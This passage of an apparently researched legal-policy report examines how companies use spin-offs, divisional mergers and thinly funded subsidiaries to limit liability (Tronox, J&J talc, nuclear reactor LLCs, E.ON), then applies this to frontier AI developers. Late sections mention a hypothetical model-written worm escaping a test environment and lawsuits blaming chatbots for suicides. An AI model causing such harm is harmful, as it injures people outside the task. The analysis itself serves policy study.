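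Gropper put the damages between $5.1 billion and $14.5 billion, according to a note by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, *Bankruptcy Court Rules that Spinoff Was a Fraudulent Transfer* (2013). The parties settled in April 2014 for $5.15 billion, near the bottom of that range. A district court approved the settlement that November, and it took effect in January 2015 after the deadline for appeals passed, according to the EPA's *Case Summary*. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that the defendants then paid the full amount plus interest.

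Public bodies and cleanup trusts were due about 88% of the net proceeds, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Announces $5.15 Billion Settlement of Litigation Against Subsidiaries of Anadarko*. The money included:

- $1.1 billion to clean up a former chemical plant in Nevada that had contaminated Lake Mead.
- $1.1 billion for a trust responsible for two dozen other sites.
- About $985 million to clean up some 50 abandoned uranium mines in and around the Navajo Nation.
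- About $217 million to repay the EPA for work at Manville, where it had spent $298 million.

The other 12%, roughly $600 million before costs, was for people with injury claims. They and the public bodies had waited almost nine years since the spin-off and six since the bankruptcy. Many had waited far longer for a cleanup. Kerr-McGee began mining uranium in 1952, and the Manville plant closed in 1956.

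The settlement was more than twice Gropper's estimate of everything Tronox owed in 2005. It could be that large because he had refused to limit damages to the creditors' unpaid claims. A court can instead award the value of the property the debtor transferred, and Kerr-McGee had transferred a business worth many times the liabilities. A failed separation can therefore cost a group more than the debts it left behind.

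### The Texas two-step

Texas law allows a company to split into two or more companies and choose which of them receives each asset and liability. Lawyers call this a divisional merger. In the Texas two-step, a company uses a divisional merger to put its injury claims in one new company and most of its business in another. The company with the claims then files for bankruptcy.

Bankruptcy stops lawsuits against that company, and judges have often extended the pause to the rest of the group. In bankruptcy, a settlement approved by enough claimants can also bind those who voted against it and, in asbestos cases, people who have not yet fallen ill. The group can therefore seek a final settlement of all the claims while keeping its main business out of bankruptcy.

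Johnson & Johnson used this method in October 2021, when it faced about 38,000 lawsuits over talc. Most of the plaintiffs were women with ovarian cancer, and others had mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. Johnson & Johnson divided its American consumer subsidiary into one company that kept the consumer brands and another, LTL Management, that took the talc claims. LTL filed for bankruptcy two days later. Johnson & Johnson denied that its talc contained asbestos or caused cancer, and said bankruptcy would resolve the claims more fairly and efficiently than separate trials.

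LTL owned a royalty business worth about $370 million, but its most valuable asset was a funding agreement. Johnson & Johnson and the new consumer company promised to pay LTL's talc costs up to the value of the consumer business, then estimated at $61.5 billion. The agreement was meant to leave claimants with access to at least as much money as before the division, which would make a fraudulent transfer claim much harder to win. Kerr-McGee's earlier promise to Tronox was capped at $100 million and nearly unusable.

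However, the funding agreement was also why the first bankruptcy failed. In January 2023 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled that only a company in financial distress could file for bankruptcy in good faith. LTL was not in distress because the agreement gave it access to tens of billions of dollars.

The bankruptcy court dismissed LTL's first case in April 2023, and LTL filed again about two hours later. It had replaced its first funding agreement with a weaker one that dropped Johnson & Johnson's own guarantee outside bankruptcy. It also offered claimants $8.9 billion over 25 years. Some claimants argued that giving up the first agreement was itself a fraudulent transfer. The bankruptcy judge dismissed the second case in July 2023 because LTL could still draw on about $30 billion and was not in immediate distress, so the court did not have to decide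 the fraudulent transfer question. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in July 2024.

In September 2024, Johnson & Johnson tried bankruptcy a third time, filing in Texas through a new company, Red River Talc, and offering about $8 billion to settle the ovarian cancer claims. It had asked claimants to vote before the filing and reported that more than 80% supported the plan. In March 2025, a bankruptcy judge in Houston rejected the plan. He found serious problems with the vote and ruled that the plan would protect too many other parties from lawsuits without the claimants' consent. Johnson & Johnson said it would not appeal and would fight the claims in the ordinary courts.

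None of the three bankruptcies produced an approved plan, so they paid talc victims nothing. The first alone halted almost all talc trials for nearly 18 months. Johnson & Johnson settled many mesothelioma claims separately, but at the end of 2025 more than 60,000 claims over its talc were still pending.

Other companies have had more success in North Carolina, which is in a different appeals circuit, the Fourth. In 2017 Georgia-Pacific, a maker of paper and building products, moved the asbestos claims against it into a company called Bestwall and promised to fund it. Bestwall filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina a few months later. Judges in the Fourth Circuit will dismiss a bankruptcy for bad faith only if the company also has no realistic prospect of reorganising, which is hard to show when a rich affiliate has promised to pay.

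In August 2025, a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit refused to end the Bestwall case. It held that a bankruptcy court can have jurisdiction over a company that is not in financial distress. By then, Bestwall had been in bankruptcy for nearly eight years without an approved plan to pay its claimants. Companies created by the manufacturers CertainTeed and Trane have used the same method in the same state.

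In the Third Circuit, if a group using the method gives the new company enough money to defeat a fraudulent transfer claim, the company may be too financially healthy for bankruptcy. If the group gives it less, the division is easier to challenge. The Fourth Circuit's rule largely removes this problem for well-funded companies, but their claimants may still wait many years.

### Separations that never reach court

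The Kerr-McGee and Johnson & Johnson cases are well known because creditors sued and judges wrote detailed opinions. A spin-off that stays solvent leaves no such record, and neither does one whose creditors settle early or can't afford a long case. The law firm Quinn Emanuel observes that companies often rearrange their assets without court interference, especially if they take several years and obtain analyses from independent professionals. The famous cases therefore can't show how common the practice is or how often it succeeds.

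The evidence of intent in the Tronox case was also unusually good, and much of it came from Lehman's files. Two of Kerr-McGee's top managers had ordered their own files destroyed when they retired in 2006, so the creditors might have had a much weaker case if the bank had kept fewer records.

### Companies that start with little money

Fraudulent transfer law can undo a separation only if the debtor gave something up. Kerr-McGee's old company had owned a large oil and gas business, and its creditors could have claimed against that business if the group had not moved it out. Many companies that do hazardous work have never owned anything comparable.

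In the worked example at the start, a group with $5 billion forms a separate company with $50 million to run a hazardous activity. The group receives shares worth the $50 million it puts in, so its existing creditors lose nothing. If an accident later does $1 billion of harm, the separate company still has its $50 million. It never owned the other $4.95 billion, so there is no transfer for a court to reverse. The victims could reach the parent only through direct liability or veil piercing.

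The law restricts how the separate company uses its money afterwards. Creditors can challenge a dividend that leaves it insolvent or with too little capital. The federal statute also covers transfers meant to hinder people who become creditors only later, so owners aren't necessarily safe if they emptied the company before the accident. But a company that spends its income as it earns it will have made few payouts for creditors to recover. A parent can also charge the company a fair price for equipment and services, because the company receives equal value in return.

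If a group moves existing hazardous work to a new company, a court may undo a transfer that leaves too little to pay for harm the group has already caused. Fraudulent transfer law therefore protects people with claims against the old company much better than it protects the new company's future victims.

Lawmakers can protect future victims by acting before the harm occurs. Texas required bonds from well operators, and the German government took a different measure when the utility E.ON planned to spin off its nuclear plants.

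## Nuclear plants owned by limited liability companies under a statutory cap

American law caps what the nuclear industry must pay for a reactor accident, and it requires reactor owners to show that they can pay up to the cap. From the late 1990s, several energy groups also moved reactors into separate companies, some of which owned nothing else, so the industry has had both an explicit cap and asset partitioning. In Germany, the government worried about who would pay to dismantle old reactors and proposed to make parent companies liable for the cost indefinitely.

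### How the Price-Anderson Act pays victims

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private companies were unwilling to build reactors if a single accident could ruin them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the industry still considers the Act's liability limits a prerequisite for building new reactors in the United States.

Under the Act, reactor owners must assume all liability for nuclear damages that courts award to the public. After a severe release of radiation, they must also give up most of their legal defences. Ordinary property and liability insurance excludes nuclear accidents, so victims depend on the money the Act provides.

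After a smaller release, the owner can still raise its legal defences, and what victims must prove depends on where they sue. In three federal circuits, a company that followed federal safety rules is protected from liability, as the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) explains. In the Eighth Circuit, victims can rely on state standards of care even if the company complied with federal ones. In May 2026, the Supreme Court declined to settle the disagreement.

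Channeling should also protect a project's lenders from victims' claims, but not all lenders are convinced. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (nuclear-news, 2026), which reposts a *Financial Times* report, describes a dispute over Japanese funding for small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. American officials had assured the Japanese side that its lenders would bear no liability for an accident, but had not put the assurance in writing.

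Money for victims comes in two layers. The first is $500 million of private insurance for each site, the most that insurers currently offer. Owners buy it from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies.

The second layer is a commitment by the owners of all large reactors to share any damage above $500 million, wherever the accident happens. They pay the same amount per reactor, up to a maximum. Lawyers call these payments retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, must adjust the maximum for inflation at least every five years. In its latest adjustment, the NRC (2023) raised it from $131.1 million to $158.0 million per reactor.

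With 95 reactors taking part, the second layer could provide about $15.0 billion, bringing the total to $15.5 billion. If that is too little, each owner may have to pay a surcharge of up to 5%, for a total of about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond this amount. Congress would then decide whether to pay the remaining victims, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

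In 2024, Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065, "with the change of a single number", according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024). The expiry date matters only for new reactors, since existing ones remain covered for as long as they operate.

No accident has reached the second layer. The most expensive has been the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available at the time and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

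### What one reactor owner owes

The table shows what the Act requires from a company that owns a single large reactor.

| Payment | Amount | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Premium for the first layer | About $1.1 million on average in 2025 | Every year |
| Retrospective premium | Up to $158.0 million | After an accident at any plant that does more than $500 million of damage, at no more than $24.7 million a year |
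| Surcharge | Up to $7.9 million | If damage exceeds both layers |

Suppose an accident does $2.4 billion of damage. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners pay the remaining $1.9 billion, at $20 million per reactor. The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same $20 million for it as owners pay for any other reactor. In a much larger accident, owners would pay the full $158.0 million per reactor over seven years because of the annual limit, so victims might wait years for some of their money.

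A group can't reduce this bill by dividing its reactors among separate companies. If it has ten reactors, it owes up to $1.58 billion before any surcharge, whether one company owns them all or each belongs to a different company. But separate ownership may affect whether anyone pays. A company whose only business is one reactor has to pay up to $24.7 million a year from that reactor's earnings, and it will have no earnings if the accident happened there.

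### Reactors in companies of their own

Utilities traditionally owned reactors directly, along with other power plants and transmission lines, and charged regulated prices that covered their costs. In the 1990s many states opened electricity generation to competition. Some utilities then moved their reactors to affiliated companies, and others sold them to large energy groups.

Many of the new owners were limited liability companies, a legal form that Wyoming introduced in 1977 and every other state later adopted. The form made it cheaper for a parent to keep a plant in its own company, because profits could flow to the parent without a separate layer of corporate tax. It didn't protect the parent any better than an ordinary corporation, whose shareholders already have limited liability.

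Schlissel, Peterson and Biewald warned in *Financial Insecurity* (2002) that a parent company could avoid paying for an accident or an expensive repair by letting its subsidiary go bankrupt. They worked for the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics and wrote the report for two advocacy groups, Riverkeeper and the STAR Foundation. One of their examples was the Indian Point 2 reactor in New York, which the energy group Entergy owned through a limited liability company, with three more companies between that one and the parent. Only two of the subsidiaries in Entergy's northeastern nuclear business had any employees other than officers.

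Entergy told Vermont regulators that its holding companies separated different kinds of financing and business, which helped it "better manage and control risks". This shows that Entergy wanted to keep risks apart, but it did not mention accident victims in that statement. Schlissel and colleagues gave several other reasons for such reorganisations, including lower taxes, management flexibility and state rules that required or encouraged companies to separate their power plants.

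They also doubted that the NRC could make a parent pay. In 1997 the NRC settled a case in which it had sought decommissioning money from a subsidiary's parent, partly because it saw a "substantial possibility of defeat" if it had to pierce the corporate veil at trial. Courts had let four earlier reactor owners keep paying for safety during bankruptcy, but those owners had other assets, and none had owed retrospective premiums. The NRC told senators in February 2002 that a bankruptcy court could order an owner not to pay the premiums, and said it would support a law to prevent such conflicts.

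Schlissel and colleagues recommended that parent companies guarantee all of their subsidiaries' nuclear obligations. They also wanted every reactor owner to secure its retrospective premiums with a bond, a letter of credit or a similar instrument that would survive the owner's bankruptcy.

According to a press report on the study, *Reactor Sales Are Said to Endanger Accident Payments*, industry representatives scoffed at the idea that the new ownership threatened the insurance system. They argued that concentrating reactors under specialist companies improved safety. Schlissel and colleagues had accepted that consolidation might bring such benefits, but a safer operator could still be unable to pay its share after an accident at another company's reactor.

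### The parents' letters of guarantee

Three senators asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, to look into the limited liability companies that owned nuclear plants. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that 11 of these companies held licences for 31 of the 103 operating reactors. Eight of them, with licences for 27 reactors, belonged to Exelon, Entergy or Constellation. Exelon Generation held the licences for 12 reactors and shared the licences for four more.

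The NRC applied the same rules to these companies as to other owners. Each had to prove that it had the first layer of insurance, which was $300 million at the time, and guarantee its retrospective premiums, which were capped at $95.8 million per reactor and $10 million a year. Owners typically documented the guarantee by sending the NRC a copy of a "bond". Unlike a Texas oil operator's bond, this was only the owner's own promise to pay American Nuclear Insurers, so it added little security if the owner ran out of money.

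The NRC didn't examine in depth whether owners could keep that promise. When it issued or transferred a licence, it checked that the owner could afford to run the reactor safely and save for its closure. NRC officials reasoned that such an owner could probably pay the premiums too. This reasoning is weak for a company with only one reactor, because the company can usually cover its running costs only while the reactor is producing electricity.

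American Nuclear Insurers was stricter and required each limited liability company to provide a letter in which its parent, or another affiliate with sufficient assets, promised to pay the premiums if the company did not. If a company had no such letter, the insurer could refuse to issue the bond. The insurer had its own money at stake because it had agreed to cover up to three defaults, or $30 million in a year, and then try to recover the money from the owners.

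Parents or their affiliates had therefore promised to pay, under contracts with the insurer. Schlissel and colleagues were right that no regulation required a parent's guarantee, but these contracts address much of their worry about accident claims.

The arrangement still had weaknesses. Exelon Generation's 12 reactors could have owed $120 million a year, four times what the insurer would advance for the entire industry, and defaults beyond that advance would have reduced the money for victims. An affiliate's guarantee is less reliable than a parent's if the parent can move money out of the affiliate. The NRC commented that GAO agreed owners could probably pay, but GAO replied that it took no position because it hadn't evaluated their assets.

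GAO found that only 15 owners still submitted financial statements for the guarantees and that the NRC had accepted the bonds since the late 1990s. This differs from what the NRC told the senators in 2002, which was that every owner used a cash-flow test to show that it could raise one year's payment of $10 million per reactor within three months. GAO is probably right, because the NRC reviewed a draft of GAO's report and called it accurate.

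### Cleanup duties are separate from accident claims

Price-Anderson covers harm to the public. A reactor owner must also clean up its own site after an accident, and the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance per site for that cleanup. When a reactor closes for good, the owner must decommission it, which means dismantling it and dealing with the radioactive material. Decommissioning cost $300 million to $400 million per plant in the early 2000s, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Owners must set money aside for it, often in a trust fund.

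The letters GAO described covered only the retrospective premiums. A separate company could therefore give its parent much more protection if a reactor closed early, before its owner had saved enough to decommission it. NRC staff warned in 1993 that a subsidiary with no other assets might renege on decommissioning, and proposed exploring new rules. The commissioners rejected the proposal and asked for more information.

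Some parent companies offered guarantees to cover the costs of running and shutting down their subsidiaries' reactors. According to Schlissel and colleagues, Constellation promised two subsidiaries whatever cash they needed to protect public health and safety, and Dominion committed $150 million for two reactors in Connecticut. For the Vermont Yankee plant, Entergy first offered $70 million in credit from two affiliates that had no physical assets. The parent company added a guarantee of up to $60 million only after Vermont officials objected.

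The NRC generally accepted guarantees of $55 million to $75 million, meant to cover a six-month shutdown, and it had no guarantee for many reactors. But 14 reactors had been out of service for nine months or longer since 1995. During such a shutdown, an owner could run out of money for safety, because it couldn't draw on the decommissioning fund until it had decided to close the reactor permanently.

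### E.ON's plan to spin off its reactors

After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close all its reactors by 2022. E.ON, the country's largest utility, announced in 2014 that it would focus on renewable energy and related businesses. It planned to move its conventional power plants, including its nuclear plants, into a new company called Uniper. World Nuclear News' *EOn to spin off nuclear assets to Uniper* reported that E.ON would give a majority of Uniper to its own shareholders in July 2016.

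Uniper would have taken on €16.6 billion of nuclear provisions, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A company records a provision in its accounts for a future cost, but it may not have set aside the cash. Uniper's ability to pay would have depended largely on its other businesses, at a time when German utilities were struggling to make money even from new fossil-fuel plants.

Under existing law, E.ON would have remained liable for Uniper's nuclear costs for only five years after the spin-off. For a spin-off in July 2016, that liability would have ended in 2021, before the last German reactors were due to close and long before anyone could finish dismantling them. The last three actually ran until April 2023.

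Politicians feared that E.ON's reorganisation would leave taxpayers to pay for nuclear waste. The Irish Times' *Eon denies focus on renewables is bid to sidestep bill for nuclear* reports that the company denied this and described the split as a response to a changing energy market. Analysts thought E.ON also wanted to ring-fence its costly nuclear plants, according to The Star's *German utility shares hit 20-year low* (2015). The analysts' opinion doesn't establish what E.ON's managers intended, and the company had a plausible business reason for the split.

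The government then drafted a law that would keep parents liable for as long as the work took, even after a spin-off. Energy minister Sigmar Gabriel called it the "parents are liable for their children law", according to Clean Energy Wire's *E.ON bows to political pressure and keeps nuclear plants*. E.ON's chief executive, Johannes Teyssen, considered it unconstitutional and said no other country had separated ownership from liability in this way. American Superfund law was a partial precedent, because it already made a site's former owners liable, though not usually their parent companies.

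In September 2015, before the draft became law, E.ON announced that it would keep its German reactors. Teyssen said the company could not wait for a court ruling that might take years. E.ON put the reactors in a separate unit called PreussenElektra and spun off Uniper without them in 2016. A version of the law took effect in 2017.

The reversal suggests that the five-year limit had made the original plan more attractive, but it doesn't prove that E.ON wanted to escape the costs. Under the new law, the company would have remained liable for reactors it no longer controlled, and even an owner that fully intended to pay would want to avoid that. E.ON's shares fell to a 20-year low after the announcement, but the company had also warned of write-downs of several billion euros, so the fall doesn't show how much investors had valued the separation.

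The German law and the American letters of guarantee both made companies outside the subsidiary pay. The letters covered accident payments up to a fixed amount. The German law covered decommissioning and waste costs, which are almost certain to arise eventually, and set no limit on what the parent might owe.

### What victims of a large accident could collect

Suppose a reactor accident in the United States does $20 billion of harm. If every owner pays, the two layers and the surcharge provide $16.3 billion, or 81 cents for each dollar of harm. In the worked example at the start, victims of a thinly funded company with no required funds collected five cents per dollar.

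The owner of the damaged reactor would pay only $165.9 million in retrospective premium and surcharge, less than 1% of the harm, and would owe the same after an accident ten times as large. It would also lose its reactor, which gives it a strong reason to be careful, but its liability adds comparatively little. Shavell's argument about injurers with limited assets applies here too, except that the statute sets the limit.

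The cap also leaves a parent with less to gain from a separate company. A parent that owned the reactor directly would owe victims only $165.9 million, and one that has signed a letter of guarantee owes that amount anyway. A separate company therefore protects the parent from accident claims only if the guarantee fails.

Only the first $500 million of the $16.3 billion is insurance. The other 97% or so depends on such promises from reactor owners, who would pay over several years. If one accident led regulators to close other reactors, many owners could lose income just when their payments were due. After the Fukushima accident, for example, E.ON lost two reactors in Germany because of the government's response. The Atomic Energy Act also allows an owner to defer its premiums if they would cause undue hardship. Schlissel and colleagues expected thinly funded owners to try this, leaving taxpayers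 to cover the gap.

Smaller reactors have less secure funding. Those under 100 megawatts don't take part in the second layer, and their owners need no more than $74 million of insurance, about 13% of their $560 million liability limit. The federal government pays any damages between the two amounts.

Harm above the cap has no guaranteed source of payment. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that Fukushima did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. It calculates that the limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion, because the second layer would apply once for each damaged reactor. Every owner would owe up to about $498 million for each reactor it owns, three times the usual maximum. If the damage matched Fukushima's, victims would depend on Congress to provide the remaining $42 billion or more.

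## Whether frontier AI training or deployment could be moved

In the industries described so far, moving hazardous work into a thinly funded company protected the owners best under five conditions. The table gives evidence from those industries for each condition and a first judgement on whether it holds for frontier AI.

| Condition | Industrial evidence | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
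| A separate company can do the hazardous work | Allied Chemical had a small outside company make its Kepone | Yes on paper, because one company can train a model and license it to another |
| The work ties up little property that victims could seize | Ringleb and Wiggins expected separation where equipment was cheap or easy to resell | Yes, if the company rents its computers |
| The harm appears late | Workers fell ill decades after they handled carcinogens | Sometimes |
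| The parent can leave operations to others | After *Bestfoods*, parents that did so rarely had to pay for cleanups | Probably not, because the parent would want to control its most important work |
| The law demands no required funds | Texas did not demand bonds from every well operator until 2002 | Apparently yes |

### The conditions applied to AI

According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a developer trains a frontier model on a huge body of data, strengthens its abilities with further training, and then releases it or uses it internally. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. One company can license these weights to another that runs the model for customers. In practice, the two would have to work closely together, because the people who trained a model usually know most about how it might misbehave,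 and fixing a problem that customers discover may require more training.

Training takes computers worth billions of dollars, but a developer can rent them and do frontier work on equipment that its own creditors can't seize. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). The contract runs through May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. Renting is an ordinary way to get computing power, and the contract isn't evidence that Anthropic wanted to limit its liability.

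Harm from AI can come quickly or slowly. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, who blame a chatbot for a teenager's suicide, sued in August 2025, about 15 months after OpenAI launched the model. That gives owners much less time to empty a company than they would have with a cancer that takes 20 years to develop. However, a thief could misuse stolen weights years after the theft. A tort case, a civil claim for a wrongful injury, can also take several years or even decades from filing to final judgment, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). But people who have already sued are existing creditors, whom fraudulent transfer law protects better than future victims.

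*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers are unlikely to cover AI catastrophes properly unless the government makes developers buy the insurance. Trout works for an AI insurer but says it did not fund the research. Business customers practically insist that developers carry some liability insurance, but he expects ordinary policies to exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. A thinly funded company could therefore buy enough insurance to win customers and still have almost no money to compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

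### A training company with rented computers

Suppose a corporate group forms a training company and gives it $2.5 billion in cash, enough to cover two months of computing rent at the rate Anthropic pays SpaceX. The company hires researchers, rents computers and trains a model. It licenses the weights to an affiliate, which sells access to customers and pays the training company enough each month to cover its costs.

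The training company would own its cash, the weights and the right to future payments from the affiliate. The weights might be worth a great deal to the group but much less to victims. Trout points out that intangible assets such as algorithms are often hard to sell when a firm fails, and a model that had just caused a disaster would probably be harder still to sell. The group could also have the affiliate own the weights from the start and pay the training company as a contractor. If the affiliate paid a fair price, creditors would have little basis for a fraudulent transfer claim.

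Suppose an accident does $20 billion of harm, and the training company also owes $5 billion to the supplier of its computers. If the victims and the supplier rank equally as creditors, they share the $2.5 billion available in proportion to their claims, which total $25 billion. The victims collect $2 billion, or ten cents for each dollar of harm.

The supplier would probably foresee this and ask for advance payment or a guarantee from the parent. A guarantee would protect only the supplier, much as Kerr-McGee's separation harmed people with injury claims but not its bondholders. The parent would owe the rent whatever happened to its subsidiary, so separation would protect it from victims' claims but not from those of its largest commercial creditor.

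The group would also have to decide which company employs the researchers. An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work. Victims can therefore claim against the training company if it employs the researchers, but if the parent employs them and lends them out, a court may hold the parent liable. A group that wanted to protect the parent would have the training company employ all the researchers, though it could still reward them with shares in the parent.

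Victims can't seize a company's research team. Trout observes that much of an AI startup's value lies in its people, and that California, where many of them work, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If the training company went bankrupt, its researchers could move to a new subsidiary and start again on rented computers. A court might treat the new company as a continuation of the old one, but the victims would have to persuade it to.

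### The parent's own negligence

As in *Bestfoods*, limited liability doesn't protect a parent company from liability for its own conduct. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. This duty doesn't come from a contract, though a contract can sometimes limit it. A licence that assigned all responsibility for safety to the training company would therefore not stop an injured stranger from suing the parent.

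A parent that only owned the shares and provided money would have done little that a victim could call careless. But a frontier AI group depends heavily on its next model, so its top executives would want to decide which abilities to develop and when the model was ready. If they cut short a safety test or ignored a warning about weak security, victims could sue the parent for its own negligence without piercing the corporate veil.

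Ramakrishnan considers a case in which an employee steals a developer's poorly protected weights and uses one of the model's dangerous abilities to kill many people. Negligence law would apply, but product liability, the body of law on defective products, would not, because the developer hadn't sold or distributed the model. Negligence law would also cover harm from a model that a developer used only internally. If the parent's own staff ran or approved the security system, the parent would be exposed to liability along with the training company.

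The victims would still have to show that the parent's negligence caused the harm. The parent could argue that the training company's staff made the decisions that mattered, or that the accident would have happened anyway. According to Ramakrishnan, courts often accept weaker proof of causation when the evidence of negligence is strong. Messages in which the parent's executives overruled safety staff could therefore help victims prove both negligence and causation.

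The parent would best limit its own liability by leaving safety decisions to the subsidiary, but this could make an accident more likely if the group's best safety experts worked for the parent. Ramakrishnan warns that liability already discourages developers from investigating risks, because a record of dangerous test results can help plaintiffs prove that the company knew of the danger. Moving training into a separate company would give the parent another reason not to ask about the risks.

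### How separation could change spending on safety

Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with assets of $5 billion and a model that could do $200 billion of harm. With no special precautions, the probability of the catastrophe is 2%. The developer can buy one of three safety regimes:

- A basic regime costs $10 million and reduces the probability to 1%.
- An advanced regime costs $50 million and reduces it to 0.5%.
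- A comprehensive regime costs $200 million and reduces it to 0.1%.

The comprehensive regime is best for society, with a total expected cost of $400 million, compared with $4 billion if the developer does nothing. The table shows the developer's own expected cost under strict liability for Ramakrishnan's $5 billion company, a richer company and a poorer one.

| Assets at stake | No precautions | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive |
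|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $1,000 million | $510 million | $300 million | $250 million |
| $5 billion | $100 million | $60 million | $75 million | $205 million |
| $500 million | $10 million | $15 million | $52.5 million | $200.5 million |

The richest company would choose the comprehensive regime, the middle one would choose the basic regime, and the poorest would take no precautions. Suppose a group with $50 billion could move this work into a company with $500 million and keep the rest of its assets out of victims' reach. The probability of the catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 2%, and expected harm from $200 million to $4 billion.

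Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue, as Shavell did, that an injurer who can't pay for the harm has better incentives under negligence than under strict liability. The argument works for the advanced regime if courts would accept that regime as reasonable care. The $5 billion company could then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million the basic regime would cost it.

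On these numbers, the company's incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime is too small, though he thinks it would be significant. The regime costs $200 million, twice what the company could expect to lose by doing nothing. The $500 million company would not even adopt the advanced regime, which costs $50 million, because it could expect to lose only $10 million by doing nothing. A negligence rule can therefore make a moderately funded developer more careful, but it does much less if a group has left the training company with very little money.

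The calculation counts only the current assets a company could lose, and Trout objects that simple models of this kind ignore future profits and aims other than money. An AI group whose model caused a catastrophe could lose customers and its licence to operate in some places, whichever subsidiary had trained the model. The group therefore has a reason to be careful even if its training subsidiary has few assets, although that reason does not necessarily get stronger as the harm to outsiders increases.

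### Hiring outside safety testers

A developer may want to move only the most dangerous part of its work, such as testing whether a model can break into computer systems. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company whose researchers ask a new model to write a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They think the company could be liable for failing to contain the worm.

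If an outside contractor with assets of $20 million had run that test and the worm had done $1 billion of harm, the contractor could pay for at most 2% of it. A company generally isn't liable for the negligence of an independent contractor it hires, although courts make exceptions, including for some unusually dangerous work. The developer's protection would therefore depend on whether the mistake was the contractor's alone.

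Hiring a contractor to run a hazardous test often wouldn't free the developer of liability. The developer supplies the model and may know more than the contractor about what it can do. It may also choose the systems the test runs on, or tell the contractor which safeguards to switch off. A developer that gave unclear instructions or hired a firm it knew to be careless could itself be negligent. Ramakrishnan's argument that negligence law still covers giving an outsider private access to a model, even if product liability may not, also applies here.

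One good reason to use outside testers is that those who don't profit from a model's release may be more willing to report that the model is dangerous. The liability problem arises if a tester takes on a risk it can't pay for. A developer could address this by agreeing to pay for test accidents or by requiring the tester to carry enough insurance.

### Four ways to move deployment

Moving deployment into a separate company protects a developer less than moving training does, because the developer's training decisions can still harm customers. If a thinly funded subsidiary sells the model to the public and it harms someone because of how the developer trained it, the victim can sue the developer for negligence and the subsidiary for selling it. If courts treat AI models as products, everyone in the chain of distribution may also face product liability. Ramakrishnan calls that question unsettled,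 but in 2025 a federal court in Florida held that a chatbot from Character Technologies was a product. The subsidiary would protect the developer mainly from liability for the subsidiary's own mistakes, such as misleading advertising or careless changes to the model.

A joint venture, in which two or more companies share ownership of a new one, would protect its owners in the same limited way. But partners that contribute money and technology usually want a say in important decisions. A partner that approves a dangerous release may be negligent too, which can give victims a second wealthy company to sue.

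A developer could instead sell through resellers that promise to reimburse it for any damages it has to pay, which is called an indemnity. This determines which company ultimately pays, but victims never agreed to it and can still claim against the developer. If the developer has to pay $1 billion and the reseller has $20 million, the indemnity is worth at most $20 million. An indemnity from a large, solvent customer is worth more, but then the victims have two companies that can pay.

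The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) claims that developers use business contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms. The institute, an advocacy group, gives no examples in its summary. It proposes a law voiding contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. This would protect small resellers from ruin, but victims could collect more only where the indemnity would have left a liable reseller with less money to pay them.

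Publishing a model's weights can also protect a developer from liability, even if the developer has plenty of money. Anyone can download and run the weights, so if a criminal uses the model in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model the criminal used. Ramakrishnan contrasts this with access through the developer's own servers, which can keep records of each user's requests.

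Even if victims can identify the model, a court may decide that the criminal's act breaks the link between the release and the harm, especially if nobody could have foreseen that act. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developers will find it hard to argue that serious misuse was unforeseeable, because many of them have publicly acknowledged the danger. In a negligence case, a jury could also find that publishing the weights was itself careless. The Future of Life Institute would go further and make the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release.

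Open release therefore gives the developer more protection than any of the other three arrangements, at least under current law. But it makes charging for the model harder, since users can run it themselves. A developer that depends on selling access would lose much of its income.

### Whom plaintiffs have sued

The early lawsuits against OpenAI give some idea of how plaintiffs deal with a group of companies. Ramakrishnan lists several that blame ChatGPT for suicides or killings. In those from August and November 2025, the first defendant in the case name is OpenAI, Inc., the group's nonprofit. In two from December 2025, it is the OpenAI Foundation, the same nonprofit under a new name. The plaintiffs therefore did not limit their claims to the company that supplied the chatbot.

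In *Raine* and several later cases, the plaintiffs also allege that chief executive Sam Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google product by a day. They say this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI has contested the *Raine* claim. If a court accepted such allegations, it would matter little which OpenAI company owned the model, because the plaintiffs could hold a company liable for what its own leaders had done.

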